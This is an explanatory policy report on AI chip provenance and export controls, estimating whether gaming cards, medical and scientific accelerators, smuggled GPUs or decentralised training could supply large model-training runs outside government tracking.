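# Dual-use AI chips: repurposed medical and consumer accelerators and the verification of chip provenance

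## What is chip provenance, and why does it matter for AI training?

Chip provenance is the documented origin of a computer chip and the history of its owners and locations. Governments are interested in the provenance of one class of chip, the AI accelerator, which does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Data-centre GPUs are meant for servers and have large, fast memory and fast links to other chips; Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference. Consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, are meant for personal computers and games. The United States already restricts who may receive powerful accelerators, and some researchers have proposed limits on AI training, under national law or by treaty. Enforcing either kind of rule requires finding out where a chip came from and who has it now.

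### How chips add up to a training run

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, software feeds data through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this thousands or millions of times. Almost all the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so each multiply-and-add counts as two. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of neural networks that learn the fine structure of the human brain, uses this convention. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it performs per second.

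There are two ways to calculate the total. The first multiplies the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six, because each token requires roughly two operations per weight to produce a prediction and four to work out the corrections. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this standard approximation to a list of published models, and gets 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The second multiplies the average speed the chips reached by the time they ran. *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers' own report on a language model that never occupied more than 512 GPUs at once, uses this method and gets 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. It compares this figure with the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties.

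The hardware route is the useful one for a verifier, which may be a government agency, an accredited auditor or an international body that checks compliance. It converts a number of chips into the largest training run they could support. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 989.4 trillion FLOP per second. Chips in real runs fall well short of their peak, partly because they wait for data and for one another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39 to 42 per cent of peak on Nvidia's GH200, a close relative of the H100, while EngGPT2 averaged about 21 per cent during one long phase. At 40 per cent, an H100 completes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip about 800 years, or 3,250 chips ninety days. At half that efficiency, finishing in ninety days would take twice as many chips.

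Those 3,250 chips also have to work together. Large networks have too many weights to fit in any single accelerator's memory. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*'s list, has 400 billion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, ten times the memory of a standard H100. Developers therefore split the weights across chips, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains. The chips must exchange results each time the weights are adjusted before they can start the next adjustment, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Consumer GPUs are at a disadvantage in large runs because their links are slower.

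Shavit estimates that ten H100s running at full theoretical speed could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year. No agency is going to track every group of ten chips, and Shavit does not propose that one should. Unmonitored chips, including older and consumer models, determine the smallest run that a verifier could hope to detect. The case for tracking chips therefore rests on the largest runs, which have kept growing. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computing used for frontier training doubled roughly every six months over the previous decade.

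### Why governments look to hardware

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than code, data or model weights, which people can copy as files. The UN board gives five reasons for focusing on hardware: frontier AI requires computing power, large installations are hard to hide, an authority can deny people access to chips, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and few companies make or own the best ones.

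Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines needed to produce them. The board says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. So monitors at a small number of plants could in principle count every new accelerator.

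Chip counts become much less precise once the chips leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown holders. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch's survey of large data centres, which relied on permits, company documents and satellite images, found the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Ordinary businesses probably hold most of the untraced chips. But the figures are rounded too coarsely to show a difference of 3,250 chips, so they cannot exclude a hidden cluster of that size, which would be large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

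Shavit points out that training a model for public benefit takes the same chips as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. A government that can only grant or refuse chips therefore can't block one without blocking the other. Shavit hopes that verification would allow narrower rules, as inspection has for nuclear technology. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and inspection has let many countries have the reactors.

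### Repurposing, diversion, and chips outside the record

Repurposing a chip means using it for training when the seller supplied it for something else. For example, a weather institute might buy 500 data-centre GPUs for forecasting and start training a language model on them two years later. The purchase was lawful, no chip has moved, and the ownership record is still accurate. Whether the institute has broken a rule depends on whether any rule or licence governed how the chips were used. Scientific computers also run neural networks at large scale. The training runs in *Samples, Sources, Space* used a total of 9.4 × 10²² FLOP on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, which is more than the language model EngGPT2 needed. This use was legitimate, but a purchase record for JUPITER's chips would look the same if the project had trained a language model.

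A firm in Malaysia might obtain a licence for 1,000 GPUs in its own data centre and quietly sell 200 of them to an undeclared buyer. This is diversion, which means moving a chip to an owner, place or use other than the one declared or authorised. Where a licence fixes the use, repurposing can also be diversion. The sale makes the record of those 200 chips false, and a physical check can expose this. The verifier may choose chips at random so that the firm cannot predict which ones it must produce. If the sample includes one of the 200, the firm has to explain why the chip is missing.

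Sampling chips from a registry cannot reveal chips that were never registered. If a packaging plant finishes 10,000 accelerators and reports 9,900, the other hundred have no registered owner to question. Chips sold before record-keeping began pose the same problem on a larger scale. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in circulation, many without the security features needed for monitoring. Finding unregistered chips requires watching factories and searching for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for hidden capacity as a separate problem, and expect it to become intractable before the others as violations require less hardware.

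A chip's holder can also deceive inspectors with a fake. If the holder sells a registered GPU and moves its serial-number label to a dead card, the inspector's count still comes out right. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn inspectors about swapped serial numbers and replicas, and cite a 2026 US indictment that alleges the use of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Their stronger remedy is attestation, in which a working chip uses a secret key stored inside it to produce a cryptographic proof of its identity that a relabeled dead card could not produce.

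### An export agency and a proposed treaty body

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export agency within the US Department of Commerce, needs to know whether a chip has stayed with its licensed buyer. Avellar and Grunewald divide this task into end location (where the chip is), end user (who finally holds or operates it) and end use (what it is used for). The usual evidence is the chain of custody, an unbroken record of who was responsible for a chip at each step from factory to present owner. That chain can be long because, although Nvidia sells some chips directly, others pass through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers before they reach a customer.

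BIS mostly holds records of sales. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments but not which chips a customer has installed today. Firms in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

A data centre in Singapore can keep every GPU in the declared building and still rent them over the internet to a company that could not lawfully buy them. BIS (2026) presented a new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from defeating its limits on physical shipments. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote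 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such companies above that limit. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent can avoid this second requirement if monthly reports list the parties, destinations and quantities of the transactions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

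The body that would check a limit on training is only a proposal, and Shavit describes two versions, a domestic regulator for companies and an international verifier for states. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses nuclear inspection as the model. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the declarations on site and follow up intelligence about undeclared places. Early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, though the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. For AI, the equivalent declaration would be a chip register, a database that links each chip's unique identifier to its current owner and, in some proposals, its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes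 a register that owners would have to update at every sale.

Diplomacy is still far from a verified cap on AI training. The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no enforcement or verification mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the November summit, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, covers human involvement in military decisions but does not mention a cap on training. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold triggers duties but does not forbid anything.

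BIS and a treaty body could use the same register for different purposes. BIS would use it to find diverted chips, each of which is a violation, and would largely ignore chips that stay with American owners in America. A treaty body enforcing a limit on training would be looking for forbidden training runs, so a few missing chips would matter little. It would still have to account for nearly all large holdings in every participating country, including those of the most trusted companies, because any sufficiently large group of unrecorded chips could carry out such a run.

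### What provenance leaves open

Good provenance records can establish a chip's origin, owner and location, but they cannot by themselves establish what it computed. The same GPU, in the same rack and under the same owner, can run a climate model one month and train a prohibited network the next. Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a neural network or doing other heavy computation. The UN board notes that power meters and monitors on the links between chips can measure energy use and traffic, but cannot show the content of the computation.

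Evidence of how a chip was used has to come from another source. Shavit proposes that software built into the chip should, at random moments, copy the weights in the chip's memory and keep a short digital fingerprint of them, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's account of the training run. The proposal also includes a directory of chip owners, because logs from registered chips would not record a run on an unregistered cluster.

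## Can chips bought for gaming train large models?

The earlier estimate that 3,250 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days was for H100s. If gaming cards could do the same work, someone could build a large training cluster from hardware that shops sell to anyone, and a record of only data-centre GPUs would not include it. Researchers have already trained small language models from scratch cheaply on gaming cards. The largest such run described below took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A run of GPT-4's size would take tens of thousands of gaming cards, and slow links between them would probably leave many idle.

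### How a gaming card differs from a data-centre GPU

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared Nvidia's RTX 5090 with several data-centre GPUs before choosing it for their training run at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory.

| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H200 (data centre) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
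| Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s | 989.5 trillion FLOP/s | 4.7 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 2.7 |
| Link to other GPUs in the same server | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7.0 |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | 1.2 |
| Cost per hour | $0.31 | $4.00 | 12.9 |

The RTX 5090 belongs to a newer generation than the H200. Nvidia also sells data-centre GPUs from that newer generation, so the gap between its best gaming and data-centre chips is wider than the gap between these two.

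The two hourly costs are not quite comparable. The H200's $4.00 is what a public rental platform was charging in August 2026. Nvidia's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most such platforms, so Luo, Cui and colleagues calculated its $0.31 by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years, which leaves out any rental company's profit. Neither figure includes the cost of the network. On these figures, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much arithmetic on the gaming card. The advantage is similar at purchase prices. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, put an H100 at $30,000 and an RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, at $2,000. The H100 costs fifteen times as much but is six times as fast.

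The gaming card is slower at arithmetic partly by design. During training, a chip multiplies numbers in a compact 16-bit or 8-bit format but keeps the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't pile up. According to Luo, Cui and colleagues, an artificial cap halves the RTX 5090's speed in this mode. A similar cap would explain why published speeds for the RTX 4090 differ by a factor of two. Schultheis and Alistarh give 165 trillion FLOP per second, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, give 330 trillion, slightly more than an A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. Anyone who uses the higher figure to work out how many cards a job needs will get half the right number.

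Too little memory can stop a run from starting, while slow arithmetic only means using more cards or waiting longer. A common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold five things: the weight itself, its latest correction, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) uses this rule to show that a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 gigabytes before any text is processed. By the same rule, an RTX 5090 is full at 2 billion weights and an H200 at almost 9 billion. Trinity Large, the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, would fill at least 200 RTX 5090s or 46 H200s.

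Training also takes memory for the intermediate results a model produces as it processes text, which the chip must keep until it calculates the corrections to the weights. For one passage of 16,000 tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion weights generates 68 gigabytes of these results. Software can discard most of them and recompute them later, which adds arithmetic. It can also keep weights in the server's main memory until a card needs them, which adds data traffic. Both methods let cards with less memory train larger models.

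Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its own memory. If it is too low, the processors sit idle waiting for numbers to multiply. The H200 has 2.7 times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090 but 4.7 times the arithmetic speed, so the gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its speed. However, Luo, Gao and colleagues attribute some of the RTX 4090's shortfall against an older data-centre chip to its memory bandwidth.

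### Why slow links matter most

Developers have three main ways to divide a large run among many cards, and they usually combine them:

- In data parallelism, each card or group of cards holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of every step the copies average their corrections, so they exchange an amount of data about as large as the model.
- In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few consecutive layers of the network and passes its results to the next card. This creates little traffic, but cards stand idle while they wait their turn.
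- In tensor parallelism, several cards share every layer and exchange partial results many times within each step. Only very fast links make this worthwhile.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in an ordinary run update one another several times a second. Data-centre GPUs do this over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between chips. Gaming cards have only PCIe, the general-purpose slot that a computer's other components also use. The 128 gigabytes per second in the table is the slot's theoretical maximum, counting both directions. The real rate is much lower because recent gaming cards normally can't send data directly to each other, even over PCIe, so the data has to go through the server's main memory.

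Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which servers with gaming cards spent about 70 per cent of their training time on communication. The training system divided each model's weights among the cards and had to gather them again for every layer. Pipeline parallelism reduces this traffic, but existing schedules can leave the cards idle for up to 30 per cent of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

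Adding cards makes the problem worse because, other things being equal, a run with more GPUs must move more data per second, both inside each GPU and between them, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points out. Epoch estimates that with current technology even data-centre GPUs could not efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Gaming cards would reach the same kind of limit in much smaller runs.

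### What researchers have trained on gaming cards

The Tsinghua run is the most complete test so far. Luo, Cui and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and then 96 for another week. The best version came close to Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on fifteen benchmarks. The run cost about $6,900, based on 22,514 card-hours at the team's own rate of $0.31 per card-hour. That figure excludes the network, failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation and salaries, so it is the cost of repeating the final run rather than developing the model.

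In the first phase each card averaged 238 trillion FLOP per second. This is more than the 16-bit peak in the table because the team did 72 per cent of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the card handles twice as fast. The cards reached about 73 per cent of the peak speed for that mix of formats. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell to 192 trillion FLOP per second, about 59 per cent of that peak, partly because the cards spent more of each step exchanging corrections.

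Such high figures were possible because the model was small enough to train without tensor parallelism and because only the cards were consumer hardware. Each server held eight cards and had a 400-gigabit network connection of the kind used in data centres, and the engineers tuned the communication well beyond a standard installation. The training run used about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, whether calculated as six times weights times tokens or as computing speed times training time. Training GPT-4 took roughly 1,200 times as much compute.

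The team says it chose the RTX 5090 for its price and because policy and cost put Nvidia's newest data-centre chips out of reach. This is relevant to export controls because a Chinese university substituted gaming cards for chips it could not get, and used them for ordinary, openly published research.

Most other experiments measure how fast gaming cards run, without training a model to completion. Luo, Gao and colleagues, also at Tsinghua, compared a server with eight RTX 4090s against one with eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Their software, RoundPipe, keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each piece to the next card in line, so no card has to wait for a particular slow layer. They tested it on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, with models of 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The gaming server reached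 at least 76 per cent of the speed of established software on the A800s.

The gaming server costs $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16. The gaming server runs at 76 per cent of the speed for 28 per cent of the price, so it processes a billion tokens for at most about 37 per cent of the cost. RoundPipe also makes the A800s up to 47 per cent faster on some of the larger models, which narrows the saving, but the gaming server was still cheaper per billion tokens for every model tested. The gaming server also fine-tuned a model with 235 billion weights, but only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each test ran on a single server. The paper discusses using several servers only as a possible extension, and the network between them would then start to matter.

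Schultheis and Alistarh worked on an even smaller scale, with four RTX 4090s in a workstation. Their program processed 7,800 tokens per second for a model with 14 billion weights and 3,400 for one with 32 billion, at 54 and 51 per cent utilisation. At that speed, training the larger model from scratch would take about six years, since the usual rule of thumb of twenty tokens per weight calls for 640 billion tokens. The only model they trained from scratch had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on at most 30 billion tokens.

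Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the memory requirement with block coordinate descent, which divides the model into blocks (three in their tests) and adjusts one while the others stay fixed. The cards then need to store corrections and running averages only for that block. Peak memory fell by more than 45 per cent, and the finished models were usually about as accurate as conventionally trained ones. But training took more steps, often two or three times as many. The largest models they trained had 7 billion weights, and the training data were small collections such as an extract of Wikipedia. They calculated the costs for models of 10 and 20 billion weights without training them.

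That paper's cost figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, the method cuts the cost of training a 7-billion-weight model on RTX 4090s to about 2.6 per cent of the conventional cost, but the detailed results show a fall from $3.37 to $3.29, a saving of about 2 per cent. The same training cost $31.22 on an A100, which makes the gaming cards look almost ten times cheaper. But the experiments used only 32-bit arithmetic, in which the RTX 4090 is nominally four times as fast as the A100. Developers of large models train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, where that advantage disappears.

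Together, the experiments support the claim that gaming cards are a good, cheap substitute for data-centre GPUs for models of a few billion weights. For larger models, the evidence is limited to speed tests in single machines and some fine-tuning.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Gaming cards are awkward to install in data centres because their three-fan coolers are too thick for most server cases and their power connectors are often in the wrong place. Workshops in China now make a business of moving the graphics chip and its memory to a slimmer board with a cooler made for server racks. The chip performs as before. Some workshops also add more memory, according to press reports collected by the think tank whose stockpiling forecast is discussed below.

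The evidence for the size of this trade is thin. Data Center Dynamics relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from factory managers and chip buyers. One manager said workers had taken apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in one December, most of them RTX 4090s. For the newer RTX 5090, TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* relies on one video from the Chinese site Bilibili, which TechRadar got through another technology site. The video shows robotic arms, automated soldering and shelves of cards. This can establish that a factory does this work, but shows little about how many cards the factory handles or who buys them.

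Even a small trade of this kind complicates record-keeping. After rebuilding, the original board and its serial-number label are gone, so a register of cards could no longer be used to trace the chip unless it recorded an identifier inside the chip.

### How many gaming cards would a large run need?

The number of cards follows from the hardware formula:

cards = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per card × utilisation × seconds)

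Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer runs RTX 5090s for ninety days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak of 209.5 trillion FLOP per second. Each card would contribute about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so reaching GPT-4's total, rounded to 2 × 10²⁵, would take about 31,000 cards.

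The upper figure, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about the highest published estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts xAI's Grok 4 near this figure. The table shows both runs at three levels of utilisation, with H100s for comparison. The power figures cover only the cards.

| Chip and utilisation | Chips for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Power | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
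|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at 40% | 31,000 | 18 MW | 770,000 | 440 MW |
| RTX 5090 at 20% | 61,000 | 35 MW | 1.5 million | 880 MW |
| RTX 5090 at 10% | 123,000 | 71 MW | 3.1 million | 1,800 MW |
| H100 at 40% | 6,500 | 5 MW | 160,000 | 110 MW |

The GPT-4 figures are plausible. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the original run used about 25,000 GPUs. If those were A100s, each was 1.5 times as fast as an RTX 5090, so 31,000 gaming cards is the right order of magnitude.

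Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. Luo, Cui and colleagues kept 96 cards busier than any row of the table assumes, and at their measured speed of 192 trillion FLOP per second per card, about 13,400 cards could train GPT-4. But their model was hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones, and the speed per card had already dropped by a fifth when the cluster grew from 24 cards to 96. No published experiment shows how 13,000 of these cards would perform together. A single copy of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would have to be split across hundreds of cards, which would need to exchange far more data. The table's lower rows show the effect of lower utilisation, with each halving doubling the number of cards and the power they draw.

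Slow links can also cancel the price advantage of gaming cards by lowering utilisation. A dollar buys 2.7 times as much arithmetic on an RTX 5090 as on an H200, so a gaming cluster at 15 per cent utilisation costs about the same per useful FLOP as H200s at 40 per cent. Below 15 per cent, the gaming cluster costs more, though a buyer who can't get data-centre GPUs may accept the extra cost.

A gaming cluster also needs almost four times the power of an H100 cluster for the same run at the same utilisation, because an RTX 5090 draws nearly as much power as an H100 but does about a fifth of the arithmetic. If other server components and cooling add half as much again to the figures in the table, the GPT-4-scale cluster draws about 26 megawatts at 40 per cent utilisation and the larger one about 660. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350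 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis before its planned expansion. The larger gaming cluster would be among the biggest data centres in the world and very hard to hide, while the smaller one would be a big industrial electricity customer but would not stand out much.

A longer training run needs fewer cards. Over a full year, GPT-4-scale training at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 7,600 RTX 5090s and a little over 4 megawatts. Supply does not seem to be an obstacle at this scale either. A ninety-day run on the older RTX 4090 would need about 39,000 cards, or ten months' output at the rate reported for that one December.

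### A forecast of Chinese stockpiling

Before 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) simulated an effort by Chinese organisations to buy as many powerful US-designed gaming cards as they could until 2035. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* considers three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter controls. In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible because the US government would react, and treats it as an upper bound. In the third scenario, improved enforcement restricts legal purchases and pushes the buyers partly into smuggling.

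The simulation produced a stockpile of hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut the number by roughly a factor of three. IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Even so, it thought the stockpile would be enough to repeat GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to supply the computing it expected GPT-5, then unreleased, to need. The stockpile would not keep China level with the frontier, and would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing as Chinese-made AI chips.

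The threefold speed gap that IAPS assumed seems slightly too low, since the H200's peak is 4.7 times that of the RTX 5090, close to the gap IAPS expected for 2035. The comparison is loose because IAPS estimated speed in real training, where a gaming card may use more or less of its peak than an H200 does. None of the experiments above trained the same large model on both kinds of chip at scale.

Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only about three times the figure for GPT-4 and less than a full generation's jump might suggest. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 100,000 RTX 5090s could do that much computing in ninety days, and IAPS thought a buyer could obtain well over that number. IAPS's claim about GPT-5 therefore holds up on the number of chips alone. Its assumption that substantial engineering could make so many cards work as one machine is harder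 to support, since the Tsinghua cluster shows this for only 96 cards.

IAPS also made its forecast conditional, because Chinese developers would have little reason to stockpile gaming cards if they could buy good domestic chips, rent computing abroad or smuggle in data-centre GPUs. Smuggling has since happened on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country, and matches about 3.1 million RTX 5090s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the median is right, smugglers delivered as much computing in a few years as the buyers in IAPS's forecast might have gathered in a decade, on chips much better suited to large training runs.

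For now, this weakens the case that gaming cards are the main gap in export controls. That could change if enforcement against smuggling improves, because gaming cards would then be one of the remaining options. The number of gaming cards Chinese developers have collected is unknown, so the central number in the forecast is still untested.

### Training across scattered sites

Some developers choose to train models over links even slower than those between gaming cards. In decentralised training, machines in different cities or countries train a single model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two forms. Large companies may spread a training run over several of their own data centres, mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Smaller participants may pool their machines over the internet. The internet projects better show what slow links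 allow, because the companies can lay dedicated fibre between their sites.

Ordinary data parallelism is impractical over household internet connections because the machines must send each other a full set of corrections to the model's weights after every training step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years this way at 60 megabits per second, a typical household upload speed.

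The usual remedy is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes their copies have made since the common starting point and continue from the result. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls by as much as 500-fold and the model is only slightly worse. Later versions send the changes as lower-precision numbers, postpone sending the smallest changes, or exchange one part of the model while the rest continues to train.

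The runs have grown quickly. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) described training a model across three countries on two continents while keeping the chips busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and showed that the method worked for a billion weights. INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, had 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. By the end of 2025 Pluralis Research had trained a model with 8 billion weights and Nous Research one with 40 billion. The largest model so far is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. It was still in training when Epoch AI made its survey, and its developers have since released it. Rahman reports that its machines spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing and compressed their messages 146-fold with almost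 no loss of quality.

Chips can spend most of their time computing and still train a model inefficiently, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of the progress. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates, far beyond anything tested, that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce the same model.

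DiLoCo requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, so it does not by itself overcome the small memory of gaming cards. A person with one RTX 5090, for example, could not join a run like Covenant-72B. Pluralis avoids this by giving each participant only some of the layers and compressing the results they exchange by up to a factor of 100. It has trained a 7.5-billion-weight model this way on a network of volunteers. The approach suits larger models better, because widening the layers increases computation faster than it increases the data participants must exchange.

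The largest training run over the internet that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts this will happen, because small projects would struggle to gather enough chips, and expects decentralised runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. Rahman is more worried about deliberate evasion and concludes from simulations that training across scattered clusters could exceed the FLOP thresholds in current laws, though much less efficiently at the largest sizes.

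A run of GPT-4's size is closer to what volunteers could supply. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers for protein simulations, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But protein simulations can run largely independently on each machine, so the project did not have to solve the communication problem that training poses.

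## Could accelerators sold for medicine and science be diverted?

Someone who can't buy AI chips openly could buy finished machines, such as medical scanners or DNA sequencers, and remove the accelerators. They could also order ordinary data-centre GPUs and tell the seller that they are for medical imaging or climate research. There appears to be no documented case of medical accelerators ending up in a training cluster. Removing chips from finished machines would be expensive and easy to notice. A false declaration is the more serious risk because inspectors have no simple way to tell training from other heavy computation.

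### The accelerators inside scanners and sequencers

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes hundreds or thousands of X-ray images from all sides, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture. GPUs do this well because the same calculation repeats across many pixels. The industrial computer maker Advantech supplied a medical equipment builder with a fairly ordinary PC for this job, containing an Nvidia Quadro GV100, a workstation card from 2018. Fujifilm uses a newer workstation card, the RTX A6000, to remove blur from images of the beating heart. According to Nvidia, Fujifilm gave up conventional processors because each image needed ten times as many calculations as before.

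DNA sequencers can contain more powerful chips. Oxford Nanopore's PromethION reads DNA by passing strands through tiny pores, and its software converts the resulting signals into genetic letters while the machine runs. The current specification, *PromethION 24/48 A-Series*, lists four Nvidia Ampere GPUs in a separate computing unit. Oxford Nanopore does not name the model, but the A100 is an Ampere GPU, and one of the unit's part numbers ends in "A100". The company also dropped "A100" from the device's name in August 2023, according to the change log in its *PromethION 24/48 A-Series IT requirements*. The earlier units, at least, probably contain A100s.

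Nvidia also sells a small computer, IGX Thor, for surgical robots, medical imaging and factories. Nvidia lists its speed as 2,070 trillion operations per second for the basic module and up to 5,581 trillion for a complete system with an added graphics card. These figures are for 4-bit numbers and assume the software can skip half the arithmetic. Dividing them by eight gives a rough speed for ordinary 16-bit training, with a factor of two for the skipped arithmetic and four for the longer numbers.

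The table shows how many of these machines would match the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take almost ten months to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Machine or card | Accelerators | 16-bit FLOP per second | Number equal to 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromethION sequencer | 4, if A100s | 1,250 trillion | 800 |
| IGX Thor system with the fastest added card | 2 | 700 trillion | 1,400 |
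| IGX Thor basic module | 1 | 260 trillion | 3,800 |
| RTX A6000, as in Fujifilm's heart imaging | 1 | 77 to 155 trillion | 6,400 to 12,800 |

The last row has a range because Nvidia's figure of 77 trillion probably refers to a 32-bit format, and the card is about twice as fast with 16-bit numbers. If each scanner has one such card, a buyer would need thousands of scanners.

### Is it worth taking the chips out?

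The sequencer is the best candidate in the table, but its price is still prohibitive. At the $30,000 per H100 that Schultheis and Alistarh assumed, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million. For 800 sequencers to cost no more than that, each would have to sell for less than $38,000, and large sequencers typically sell for several times as much. A buyer who can't get H100s at any normal price might still pay the premium.

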